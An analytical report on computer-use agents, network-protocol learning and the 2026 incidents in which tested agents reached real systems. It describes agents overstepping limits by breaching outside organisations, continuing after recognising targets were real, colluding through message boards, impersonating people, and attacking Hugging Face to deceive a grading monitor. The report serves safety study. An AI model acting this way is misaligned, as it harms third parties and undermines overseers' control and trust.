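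Agents have been tested less on changed layouts. Hu and colleagues point out that recorded demonstrations capture one version of an interface, while real sites keep changing through updates, redesigns and A/B tests, which show different versions to different visitors. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of websites partly to prevent such changes. This makes its results repeatable, but they don't show what happens when the library moves its "Renew" link. When Qwen-CUA's developers tried it on ordinary websites through a browser extension, unfamiliar layouts were among the problems they encountered.

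### Clicking or commands?

Command-line commands can save an agent many steps, but it has to know when to use them. *Qwen-CUA* compares two agents with and without command-line access on MyPCBench, a set of tasks built around one user's files, accounts and history.

| Agent | Turns, screen only | Turns, with commands | Score, screen only | Score, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 69.3 | 53.4 | 51.6% | 41.8% |
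| Qwen-CUA | 63.6 | 49.1 | 58.7% | 55.1% |

Commands cut the number of turns by almost a quarter, but both agents completed fewer tasks. The developers think the agents switched between the two methods unnecessarily or at the wrong time, and that more training on mixed tasks could fix this. Qwen-CUA's smaller drop in completed tasks fits that explanation, but the developers haven't yet tested the training they propose.

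Agents on *OSWorld 2.0* differed widely in how much they worked through code and how much through the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% on programmatic work and 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 earned no credit on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7, but it didn't fully complete more tasks than Opus 4.7. It had trouble when a requirement appeared only on the screen during a task. These figures come from one run per model, and the models differ in many other ways, so the choice of method may not explain the results.

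A screen agent can also save turns by sending several actions at once. When allowed to do this, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 103 turns per task on *OSWorld 2.0* instead of 191. The share of tasks it fully completed rose from 18.5% to 20.6%, a difference of only about two tasks, and the cost per task fell slightly, from $76 to $72.

The main advantage of clicking is that it works on software that has no commands. Hu and colleagues give older systems in finance and healthcare as examples. They also cite a 2018 article for the estimate that 60% to 80% of business workflows are accessible only through a graphical interface, though that share may have changed since then.

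## Can agents learn network protocols as well as screens?

When an agent clicks a button or runs a command, other software usually turns that action into network messages. Researchers have also trained agents that work much closer to the network, but most of these agents don't need to know what the messages contain to make their decisions. There is little evidence that an agent can learn from scratch to exchange messages in a protocol such as HTTP.

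People may describe any of the following tasks as learning a network protocol, although they demand very different skills.

| Task | What the agent chooses | What existing software does |
|---|---|---|
| Directing traffic | A packet's route, or when to transmit | Writes and reads all the messages |
| Choosing messages | Which ready-made message to send next | Gives each message its format |
| Composing messages | Every byte of a message | At most, delivers the bytes |
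| Calling a program | A command or function and its arguments | Carries out the whole exchange |

### Directing traffic

Routers pass packets (small blocks of data) to one another until the packets reach their destination. Peshkin and Savova, in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing*, simulated networks in which every router was a separate agent. Each router observed a packet's destination and chose which neighbour to send it to. The reward depended on how long the packet took to arrive, with a penalty for loops. The routers learned using a method from the same family as REINFORCE.

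One test network had 36 routers in two halves joined by only two links. In light traffic, the learned policy was slightly slower than the alternatives because it kept sending a few packets down random links. In heavy traffic, it beat both Q-learning and a fixed rule that always used the shortest path. The researchers then moved one link, which made it useful to split traffic between two routes. In this network, the learned policy also beat a method that used the length of every queue in the network, because that method sent all packets for the same destination the same way until its next update.

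Peshkin and Savova started their agents from the shortest paths and left 1% of choices for exploration, because with random starting policies the results depended heavily on the learning rate and the network often got stuck with very poor routes. *Toward Packet Routing with Fully-distributed Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) gave each of 25 routers its own neural network. Training from random parameters took a very long time, but it was quick once the networks had first learned the lengths of the shortest paths. As with web agents, some prior knowledge made the early attempts good enough to learn from.

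Reinforcement learning can also decide when devices transmit on a shared radio channel, where overlapping transmissions collide and are lost. In ALOHA, a simple method, a device transmits as soon as it has a packet, which works badly when the devices have a lot to send. In *Towards Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Protocol Synthesis*, Dutta and Biswas (2021) let a single device choose a transmission probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and rewarded it for throughput, the amount of data that got through. The device reached ALOHA's maximum throughput and, unlike ALOHA, kept it as the load increased, by discarding some of its packets.

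With several devices, the reward also included a measure of fairness. When Dutta and Biswas rewarded two devices only for their total throughput, one device's throughput fell to zero under heavy load and the other used the whole channel, which was the best solution under that reward.

Learning slowed as the number of devices grew, and it almost stopped at seven. Each device's choices then had too little effect on the number of collisions for it to learn much from them. *Reinforcement Learning for Protocol Synthesis in Resource-Constrained Wireless Sensor and IoT Networks* (Dutta, Bhuyan and Biswas, 2023) describes a later version that offered 21 transmission probabilities and gave a reward of +50 when throughput and fairness both improved, and −50 otherwise. It adapted to changing traffic in a network of 12 devices. This doesn't necessarily mean it scales better, because each device was in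 range of only some of the others.

*RayNet* (2023), which introduces a simulator for this kind of training, lists further uses such as controlling congestion, setting video bit rates and deciding what to cache. It also notes that training on a real network can be slow because the network has to carry all the traffic that a half-trained policy generates.

In the routing and channel-access studies, the agents learned where or when to send packets that other software had already written. None of them shows an agent learning the format and meaning of a protocol's messages.

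### Changing the actions a router can take

The choice of actions can matter as much in routing as it does on a screen. In *Adaptivity in Agent-Based Routing for Data Networks* (Wolpert, Kirshner and colleagues, 1999), each router chooses what proportion of its traffic to send down each link, such as 60% down one and 40% down another, instead of taking the more obvious action of picking one link for the next packet. Traffic can be split this way because a router handles a long stream of packets.

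Proportions are also easier to learn about than separate links. Sending 60% of packets down a link usually has much the same effect as sending 65%, so one measurement helps predict the results of nearby settings. A measurement of one link is much less useful for predicting the results of using another. The learning program estimated the effect of an untried proportion from the 12 most similar settings it had tried.

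The researchers tested this on a small simulated network with two traffic sources and compared it with Bellman-Ford, a standard shortest-path method that does not learn.

| Routing at the two sources | Routing elsewhere | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | Bellman-Ford | 1,537,914 |
| Bellman-Ford | Set proportions | 1,180,252 |
| Learned proportions, best version | Set proportions | 500,065 |
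| Best constant proportions, found by exhaustive search | Set proportions | 444,637 |

Wolpert and colleagues emphasize that just changing the action space can bring very large improvements. Their best learned version had about a third of the delay of Bellman-Ford, but part of that gain came from routers that did not learn. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ only at the sources, where the delay fell by 58%.

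The new actions allowed much better policies in the experiment, since even constant proportions greatly reduced the delay. The experiment does not show how much easier these actions were to learn, because it did not include a learning agent that picked one link at a time. Peshkin and Savova's routers got a similar benefit while still choosing one link per packet. They chose each link at random according to learned probabilities, which split the traffic among the links over many packets.

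### Choosing among ready-made messages

*Towards Joint Learning of Optimal MAC Signaling and Wireless Channel Access* (Valcarce and Hoydis, 2020) came closer to teaching agents a protocol. Its agents were simulated mobile devices that had to deliver packets to a base station. The base station could send a device permission to transmit, an acknowledgement that a packet had arrived, or nothing. The device could request permission or send nothing. At each step it also chose to transmit its oldest packet, delete that packet from its queue, or wait.

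The agents had to learn what the base station's messages meant. They received a reward of −1 at every step until all packets had arrived and the devices had deleted their copies, so they could score better only by finishing sooner. With Q-learning, they learned to use the messages and finished faster than devices following hand-written rules. For example, when transmission errors were rare, they sometimes deleted a packet without waiting for the acknowledgement.

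Valcarce and Hoydis measured how strongly each message from the base station influenced the device's next action, to check whether the agents had ignored the messages and just found a good time to transmit. Across training runs, this influence had a correlation of 0.91 with performance. That is good evidence that the agents had learned what the messages were for, although it does not prove that using them caused the better results.

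Two devices needed several million training episodes to learn this small vocabulary and deliver two packets each, even though a device had only six combinations of actions at each step. Performance fell quickly when the trained devices had more packets to deliver, and the researchers struggled to get training on more packets to converge. They used a table of values for this proof of concept and expected neural networks to scale better.

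The agents also didn't have to compose messages. They chose each one from a short list of numbers, so its format was always valid, and the signalling channel never lost or corrupted it. *Unboxing MAC Protocol Design Optimization Using Deep Learning* (2020) describes *DeepMAC*, a related project in which an agent designs a Wi-Fi access protocol by choosing which building blocks to include. Engineers wrote the blocks in advance, so this agent didn't have to learn to write messages either.

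### Composing a message byte by byte

A minimal HTTP/1.0 request for a website's home page is 18 bytes long. It consists of the word GET, a space, a slash, another space, the text "HTTP/1.0" and two line endings of two bytes each. If a policy gives all 256 possible bytes the same probability, its chance of producing this request is

(1/256)¹⁸ = 2⁻¹⁴⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴

An agent sending random bytes at a billion attempts a second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years on average to produce a valid request for one particular web page. Accepting requests for any other page as well would raise its chance of success by less than 50%, because each extra character in a page's address is another byte to get right.

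An agent gets no partial credit for sending 17 of the 18 bytes correctly, so this is the same exploration problem as the row of exact clicks. If the server confirmed each correct byte, the agent would need at most 18 × 256 = 4,608 tries. A policy with some knowledge of the format does far better than random guessing. If it gives each correct byte a probability of 50%, it succeeds about once in 262,000 attempts. At 90% it succeeds 15% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 83% of the time.

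Before a browser can send this request, its computer has to open a TCP connection. The computer sends an opening message containing a number. The server acknowledges that number and sends back a 32-bit number of its own. The computer must then reply with the server's number plus one. An agent that guesses this value at random succeeds about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts.

An agent that can read the server's message has a much easier task, because the message contains the number and the agent only has to copy it and add one. In bytes, the number 1,000 is 0, 0, 3, 232, and the correct reply is 0, 0, 3, 233. Copying the first three bytes and adding one to the last works for 255 of every 256 numbers. It fails when the last byte is 255, because the agent then has to carry, as when 0, 0, 3, 255 becomes 0, 0, 4, 0.

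Zaremba and Sutskever's tape experiments showed that a small network can learn to copy with the help of reinforcement learning, and later work by Zaremba and colleagues included addition. Those agents received frequent rewards and practised on short problems first. A TCP server provides neither frequent rewards nor short practice problems, and it normally rejects a wrong acknowledgement number without indicating how far off it was.

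The TCP message also contains a 16-bit checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message that lets the receiver detect errors. An agent that guesses both the acknowledgement and the checksum at random succeeds about once in 281 trillion attempts. The checksum is harder to learn than the acknowledgement because it depends on the whole message rather than on four bytes that the agent can copy. If the checksum is wrong, the server discards the message without replying, which gives the agent even less to learn from.

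### Feedback from reply codes

Some protocols confirm progress between messages. FTP, a protocol for transferring files, uses short text commands, and the server answers each with a three-digit code. In an example from *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024), the server sends 220 when the connection opens to indicate that it is ready. It answers a valid USER command with 331 to request a password, and a successful PASS command with 230 to confirm the login.

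Suppose a task requires four commands in the right order, and the agent has 20 templates to choose from. If it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right, it may need to try all 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences. If a reply code confirms each correct command, it can find them one at a time, in at most 4 × 20 = 80 tries. If a wrong command closes the connection, the agent also has to repeat the commands it already knows, but that is still far less work than trying every sequence.

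Without templates, the agent has to discover the commands. FTP's original standard defines about 30 four-letter commands out of 456,976 possible four-letter strings, so roughly one random string in 15,000 is a command. An agent could find some by trying random strings, because the server replies with a different code when it does not recognize a command. But that code does not show which letters were wrong, so the server's codes help the agent learn the order of messages much more than their spelling. The agent also can't learn a password from these codes, so the password has to be in its instructions, like the library card number.

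Software testers already use reply codes in this way. In fuzzing, a program sends a server many varied messages to find faults. The fuzzing tool AFLNet works out the server's state from its reply codes and favours messages that lead to new states. It searches by changing messages and keeping the useful changes. This is not reinforcement learning, but it benefits from the same step-by-step feedback.

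A learned description of the protocol can make this search more effective. In *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021), adding one to AFLNet raised its test coverage of an FTP server from 57% to 69%. The reply codes can also be informative. In an example from the paper, the sequence 331, 230, 550, 550 shows that the login worked but that the server could not create a folder or find a file.

Reply codes are an imperfect guide, however. Not all protocols have them, and *APFuzz* (2026) points out that one code can acknowledge several different kinds of request. In HTTP, for example, a server can return 200, meaning success, with either a completed renewal or an empty form. *StateAFL* (2021) found that a tester relying on the codes misjudged the server's state and wasted messages on states that were really the same. It inspected the server's memory instead, which is possible when testing one's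 own software but not when using someone else's website.

Rewarding an agent for every HTTP 200 response could teach it to request the home page over and over, so training would still need a final check that the card had been renewed.

### What agents and models have learned to write

There is little evidence that agents can learn to compose messages from scratch. *Towards Runtime Verification of Programmable Switches* (2020) comes close, with a Q-learning agent that starts from random parameters and acts directly on the bytes of a packet. The agent receives a reward at each step rather than only after a complete exchange. But it is looking for packets that expose bugs in network switches, and it does not have to understand a reply or continue a conversation, so its success would not show that it could use HTTP.

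Other methods have learned more about real protocols than reinforcement learning has. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) describes programs that sent messages to the TCP software in Windows 8 and Ubuntu 13.10 and observed the replies to learn how it behaved, including which kinds of message were possible in each state. A separate component, the mapper, translated between a few abstract actions and actual packets, so the learning program did not have to write packets. The survey also describes *Discoverer*, which worked out the message formats of HTTP and two binary protocols from recorded traffic, which serves much the same purpose as demonstrations of a web task.

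Pretrained language models have a large advantage with text protocols because their training data includes code, documentation and examples. *ChatHTTPFuzz* (2024) uses a model to write HTTP requests that test the software on internet-connected devices. The model reads the code that handles a request and writes a new request to match that code. It didn't have to learn the basic format by trial and error.

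Binary protocols are less like ordinary text. In *LLMPot*, Vasilatos, Mahboobeh and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate an industrial controller, a small computer that runs equipment in settings such as factories and water plants. The model served as a decoy for studying attacks. It received a request as a string of hexadecimal digits and had to produce the controller's reply in the same form. In Modbus, one of the two protocols they used, a short reply is 11 bytes long and has to repeat the request's identification number and include its own correct length.

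The researchers fine-tuned ByT5 on pairs of requests and replies. ByT5 is a pretrained model with 300 million parameters that processes individual bytes instead of words or word parts. The table shows how the fine-tuned model did with different amounts of data, which they divided between training and testing.

| Requests and replies in the dataset | Valid replies | Exactly correct replies |
|---|---|---|
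| 200 | 85.0% | 59.5% |
| 800 | 98.5% | 85.8% |
| 1,600 | 99.3% | 85.3% |

A valid reply has the right format, but it may report a different value than the real controller would. The gap between the last two columns suggests that the model learned the format more reliably than the device's contents.

A model with 580 million parameters did no better on the larger datasets. Llama 3.2, with a billion parameters, produced almost no correct replies. Vasilatos and colleagues suggest that this is because its tokens group characters in ways that do not fit the fields of a packet. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because the two models also differ in other ways.

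The training was supervised, so the results don't show whether the model could have learned Modbus through trial and error. The model learned only the functions in its training data and gave invalid replies to requests for any others. In this test it treated each request separately, which is simpler than keeping track of a long exchange. Ordinary software handled the TCP connection.

A general model can sometimes do even the lower-level work. In *How Fast Does Claude, Acting as a User Space IP Stack, Respond to Pings?* (2026), Adam Dunkels describes having Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, answer pings, which are short messages that request a reply from another computer. Claude received the raw packets as hexadecimal digits, read their fields and wrote the replies. It calculated the checksums without a library or script.

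No one had trained Claude to answer pings using rewards from the network, so at least one general model could already do it without that training. But a ping is one of the simplest network exchanges. Most of the reply is a copy of the request with the addresses swapped, and a single demonstration does not show how often a model gets the details right. Understanding long recordings of traffic is harder, and *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (2026) treats how well language models can do this as an open question.

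### Commands, libraries and tool protocols

For most purposes, an agent has no reason to write packets. It can submit the library form with a command of about 70 characters using curl, a standard command-line program for transferring data. Curl finds the server's address, opens the TCP connection, sets up encryption and writes the request. It also counts the bytes in the form, because the request must include that number. The agent supplies only the page's address, the name and the card number.

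Writing a 70-character command is still very difficult for an agent that starts from scratch. Humphreys and colleagues' agent failed to find and delete a file from a command line, even after training on millions of demonstrations across many tasks. A pretrained model has an easier start and can learn more from error messages. If curl reports that it could not find the server, a model that can read the message can respond by checking the address, whereas for an agent without language the message would be just another unfamiliar string.

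Libraries do the same work inside a program. *TrafficLLM* (2025) generates artificial traffic by using a language model to produce the values for a packet's fields. Scapy, a library for building packets, can then turn those values into complete packets in the standard format. The model is suited to choosing values that depend on the situation, and ordinary code is suited to the formatting and arithmetic, which have exact rules.

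Agents that run on language models already depend on such software whenever they contact a remote model. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) recorded the network traffic from 1,000 queries to each of several models. In the exchange it describes, a query begins with a TCP handshake and an HTTP request to a local server. Another exchange then sets up encryption before the query goes to the remote model. The language model did not have to write these messages.

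Tool protocols make this arrangement more general. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a program offer functions to an agent in a standard way. The program lists each function's name, description and arguments. The model writes the name of the function to call and the values for its arguments, and other software packs them into a message and sends it.

Suppose the library offers five functions in this way, each of which takes a name and a number. If the agent copies both values from its instructions, there are only ten possible calls, including those with the two values in the wrong order. A correct call is therefore easy to find by sampling, and GRPO can reinforce it. *DeepDiver* shows that reinforcement learning can work at this level. Its agent learned when to search the web and what to search for, while existing software handled the network.

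Libraries do not cover every device or protocol. Writing individual bytes is useful when equipment uses an undocumented protocol, or when an engineer wants to test how a server responds to malformed messages that a normal library would refuse to send. Even then, an agent that can program may do better to write and test a small library once than to compose every message itself. Vasilatos and colleagues' model learned its raw replies from traffic that an ordinary client program had generated, and they recommend using existing libraries to build that client for each new protocol.

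## Does skill with interfaces give an agent access to outside systems?

A browser that can submit the library form can submit forms to almost any other website, and curl will contact any address the agent gives it. Karpathy joked about a superintelligence learning TCP/IP, but there is a serious argument behind the joke.

Most software can be reached through a few kinds of interface, mainly web pages, command lines and HTTP requests. Designers also follow shared conventions, so a login page at a library works much like one at a bank or a hospital. An ordinary script that renews library cards is useless on any other site, but an agent that learns the same job also learns to follow links, fill in fields and read error messages. It can use those skills on systems that nobody chose for it. Developers can give an agent this ability unintentionally by training it on many different tasks and connecting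 it to the internet, which it needs for most useful work. If the reward depends only on the result, training also favours using any system that helps produce that result, whoever owns the system.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that skills carry over to unfamiliar systems. Agents in 2022 often failed on pages built from real websites, and Qwen-CUA's developers found that unfamiliar layouts still caused problems in 2026. But the argument doesn't depend on perfect transfer. An agent that fails with 99 out of 100 unfamiliar systems can still work with one, and trying another hundred takes little effort.

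OpenAI researchers raised an early version of this worry in their 2021 paper on WebGPT, a form of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a text-based browser. WebGPT could only send queries to a search engine and follow existing links. The researchers wrote that a model that could also fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Even if no human demonstration included this behaviour, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen it once the model happened to try it. They considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low because its actions were limited and its abilities modest. They also argued that the burden of proving live web access safe should grow as models become more capable.

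### Four conditions for access

Access means being able to read from a system, write to it or run things on it, with or without permission. An agent needs four things to gain access.

| Condition | On the library's website | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| A network route | The agent's computer can reach the library's server | The deployer, who runs the agent |
| Working skill | The agent can operate the page or the API | The developer, through training |
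| Permission or credentials | The agent has a card number or a staff password | The target, and anyone who holds a credential |
| Time | The agent finishes before someone stops it | The deployer and the target |

An agent can have valid credentials without having permission to use a system. A library's server checks a card number or password and treats anyone who supplies a valid one as its owner, whether or not the library agreed to let an agent in. Some systems check very little, and many wikis let any visitor write to them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered.

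More time allows more attempts, which raises the chance that one succeeds. If 700 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a system, and their chances are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. If that agent can tell the others what it found, all 700 then have a way in.

If the four conditions were independent, skill alone would be fairly harmless, because the deployer could withhold the network route and the target could withhold the credentials. The concern is much more serious if a skilled agent can meet the missing conditions itself. Several incidents in 2026, nearly all in tests, are relevant to whether agents can do this.

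### Tests with an open connection

In some tests, agents reached outside systems because a connection already existed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model got into the real systems of three organisations.

All six runs took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, it did have access.

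In four of the runs, all affecting the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then reached more of that company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application.

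Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how Claude behaves when it meets a real system, because Anthropic doesn't report how many runs met one. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

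Irregular's other clients had similar incidents. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), models that Irregular was testing for OpenAI and Meta attacked real organisations. Collins (2026), in *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing*, reports that Google disclosed that its agents had got into three outside companies. The total is unclear because Irregular did not say, in the account of the failures it published in August, how many tests had ended in an attack on a real system. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like one.

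These cases involve models from four developers, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to one company's training. But they share a contractor, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than four unrelated incidents would be.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

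In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
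|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate is 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, which also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Because the runs influenced one another, the real difference between the two models may be smaller than the difference between these rates.

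### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files.

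The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a specified fault in software. The benchmark's creators say they unintentionally included targets that can't be exploited in the intended way, about 30% to 40% of the total. Agents given these targets began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents, and on 8 July one set up what became the main message board.

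By 11 July, agents on the board had working Hugging Face credentials and a way to read data from its servers. Within about a day they had spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure and reached several private database records and code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

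Most of the agents took no part in the attack, but those that found the others and learned of the plan rarely stayed out. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. If the total was at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of all the agents took part, compared with 58% of those on the board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

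Hugging Face's internal systems were probably not among the agents' practice tasks, so the intrusion is fairly strong evidence that skill with commands and networks can carry over to systems the agents weren't trained on. It also shows that agents can sometimes obtain a network route and credentials that nobody gave them. METR believes that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have reached some of the same milestones, so the intrusion is weaker evidence about what one agent can do.

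METR's evidence also has limits. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. It was also one of the two models in the attack, although about 95% of the agents involved ran on the other, an unreleased OpenAI research model.

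### The tests that reached Epoch AI

In the October tests, Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked the agents to retrieve the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, the company repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but didn't tell them to attack anything. It wanted to see whether an impossible task would lead to unauthorised behaviour even with the model's built-in protections switched on.

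On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to an address that Epoch had set up for the purpose. They also sent Epoch 487 messages, posing as its employees in some of them. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

The two organisations then moved the tests to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents returned to the real one. Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent its live site over 65,000 more requests.

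Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data. On a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, however, one agent used a technique shared by another agent to obtain credentials and complete its task. Whether this kind of behaviour succeeds can therefore depend on how well a site is protected.

Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch hasn't independently verified this. Trajectory Labs has also acknowledged failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent.

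### Who supplied what

The next table compares how each group of agents met the conditions for access, leaving out skill, which training had already supplied.

| Tests | Network route | Credentials | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, at Irregular | Open by mistake | Agents took some from the systems they entered | One agent stopped itself; Anthropic found the other runs in a later review |
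| AISI's | Open on purpose | Agents created accounts on public services | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of a security alert |
| OpenAI's | Closed, but agents found one | Agents found working credentials | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Trajectory Labs' | Open at first, then restricted | None for private data on the live site | Trajectory Labs intervened after reading the transcripts |

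In three of the four cases, the network route was open from the start, and in Anthropic's and AISI's tests it stayed open throughout. Closing it there would have prevented the incidents with little effort, at least with the models involved. The OpenAI and Trajectory Labs cases show that a restriction is less reliable when capable agents spend days looking for a way around it. No deployer gave an agent permission to use the private systems it reached.

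People usually noticed the incidents late. Anthropic's earliest incidents date to April, but it found them only in July, when the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to review old transcripts. The two affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't detected anything. AISI acted within minutes of its alert, but by then some activity had been going on for up to three days.

OpenAI had more warning than the others. Its technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator access to an internal system that the agents used to install software. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage in that system, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the system and restarted on 7 July, the day before agents set up the new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face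 breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

### Limits set by websites and the law

A website's owner can control access even when the deployer doesn't, by requiring a login, limiting the number of requests, or blocking traffic that seems automated. Many owners also publish a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to leave certain pages alone, but the server usually delivers those pages anyway.

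These measures had mixed results in 2026. Hugging Face turned away some of OpenAI's agents as bots, but others kept looking for another way in. The public registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package, but only after about an hour. The open-source maintainer rejected the harmful code. AISI warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on someone being alert, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

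Agents also reduce the time that owners have to repair known faults. In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers were using language models to scan software updates, identify the fault each one fixes, and build an attack before other users install the update. According to a Greek news report, Enikos' *Google*, Google described this as happening without human involvement, yet the threat level it announced assumes at least one human operator. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said the attacks exploited unrepaired faults much faster and on a larger scale, without depending on pioneering methods. These cases show that the skills are useful outside tests, but not what agents do unprompted, because people chose to attack.

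Terms of service also limit what an agent is allowed to do. GitHub, which hosts software projects, confirmed that some of the activity in AISI's tests broke its terms, and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind. Because a contract or law can't itself block a request, it affects what an agent does only if the developer trains the agent to respect it or the deployer restricts the agent to avoid the consequences.

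Computer-crime law was written with human intruders in mind. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires that the person knows the access is unauthorised. These tests are hard to apply to Anthropic's incidents because the company believed its agents had no internet access, and the agents aren't legal persons who could be charged. Civil claims for negligence don't depend on intent in the same way, so they may be more relevant.

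Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and disclosure (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Enikos reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

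### Faulty tests or a general tendency?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. Claude had instructions to break into a system and a prompt describing its environment as a simulation without internet access, so it assumed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. A target's realism was weak evidence that it was real, since such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic thinks Claude might not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly defined which systems were in scope.

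This explains much of what happened at Irregular, but less of what happened elsewhere. AISI's agents had internet access by design. Some of their prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. AISI reports mixed evidence on how far the agents thought the scenario was fictional. According to METR, the agents at OpenAI recognized that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. Even among Anthropic's own cases, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real.

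A faulty test can put a real system within an agent's reach, but it doesn't explain why an agent continues when it knows the system is real. The incidents better fit a narrower tendency of some models to try other routes, including ones they have reason to think are forbidden, when the permitted route to a goal is blocked or very difficult. Trajectory Labs' tests support this, since those agents weren't doing a hacking exercise and had their usual protections. But the company designed the tests to provoke such behaviour, and a user with an ordinary request, such as renewing a library card, is unlikely to set an impossible task and forbid the agent to give up.

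No one knows how common the tendency is in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that these didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The later cases involve more developers and a different kind of task. Most of them come from companies that went looking for incidents after the Hugging Face one, so we can't infer from the number of reports in late 2026 whether the behaviour was becoming more frequent.

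Anthropic notes that only the most recent of its three models stopped on its own, which is consistent with newer models responding more appropriately. This is very weak evidence, because that model and Mythos 5 had one run each, in different scenarios. Mythos 5 was also newer than Opus 4.7, yet it produced most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests.

### Score or access?

An agent may seek access because that helps with an assigned task or because the agent values access for its own sake. The Hugging Face case is the best evidence about these motives because METR could read the agents' reasoning.

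In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. METR later found that many agents had already worked out the text they had to submit, but believed that a second model would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it.

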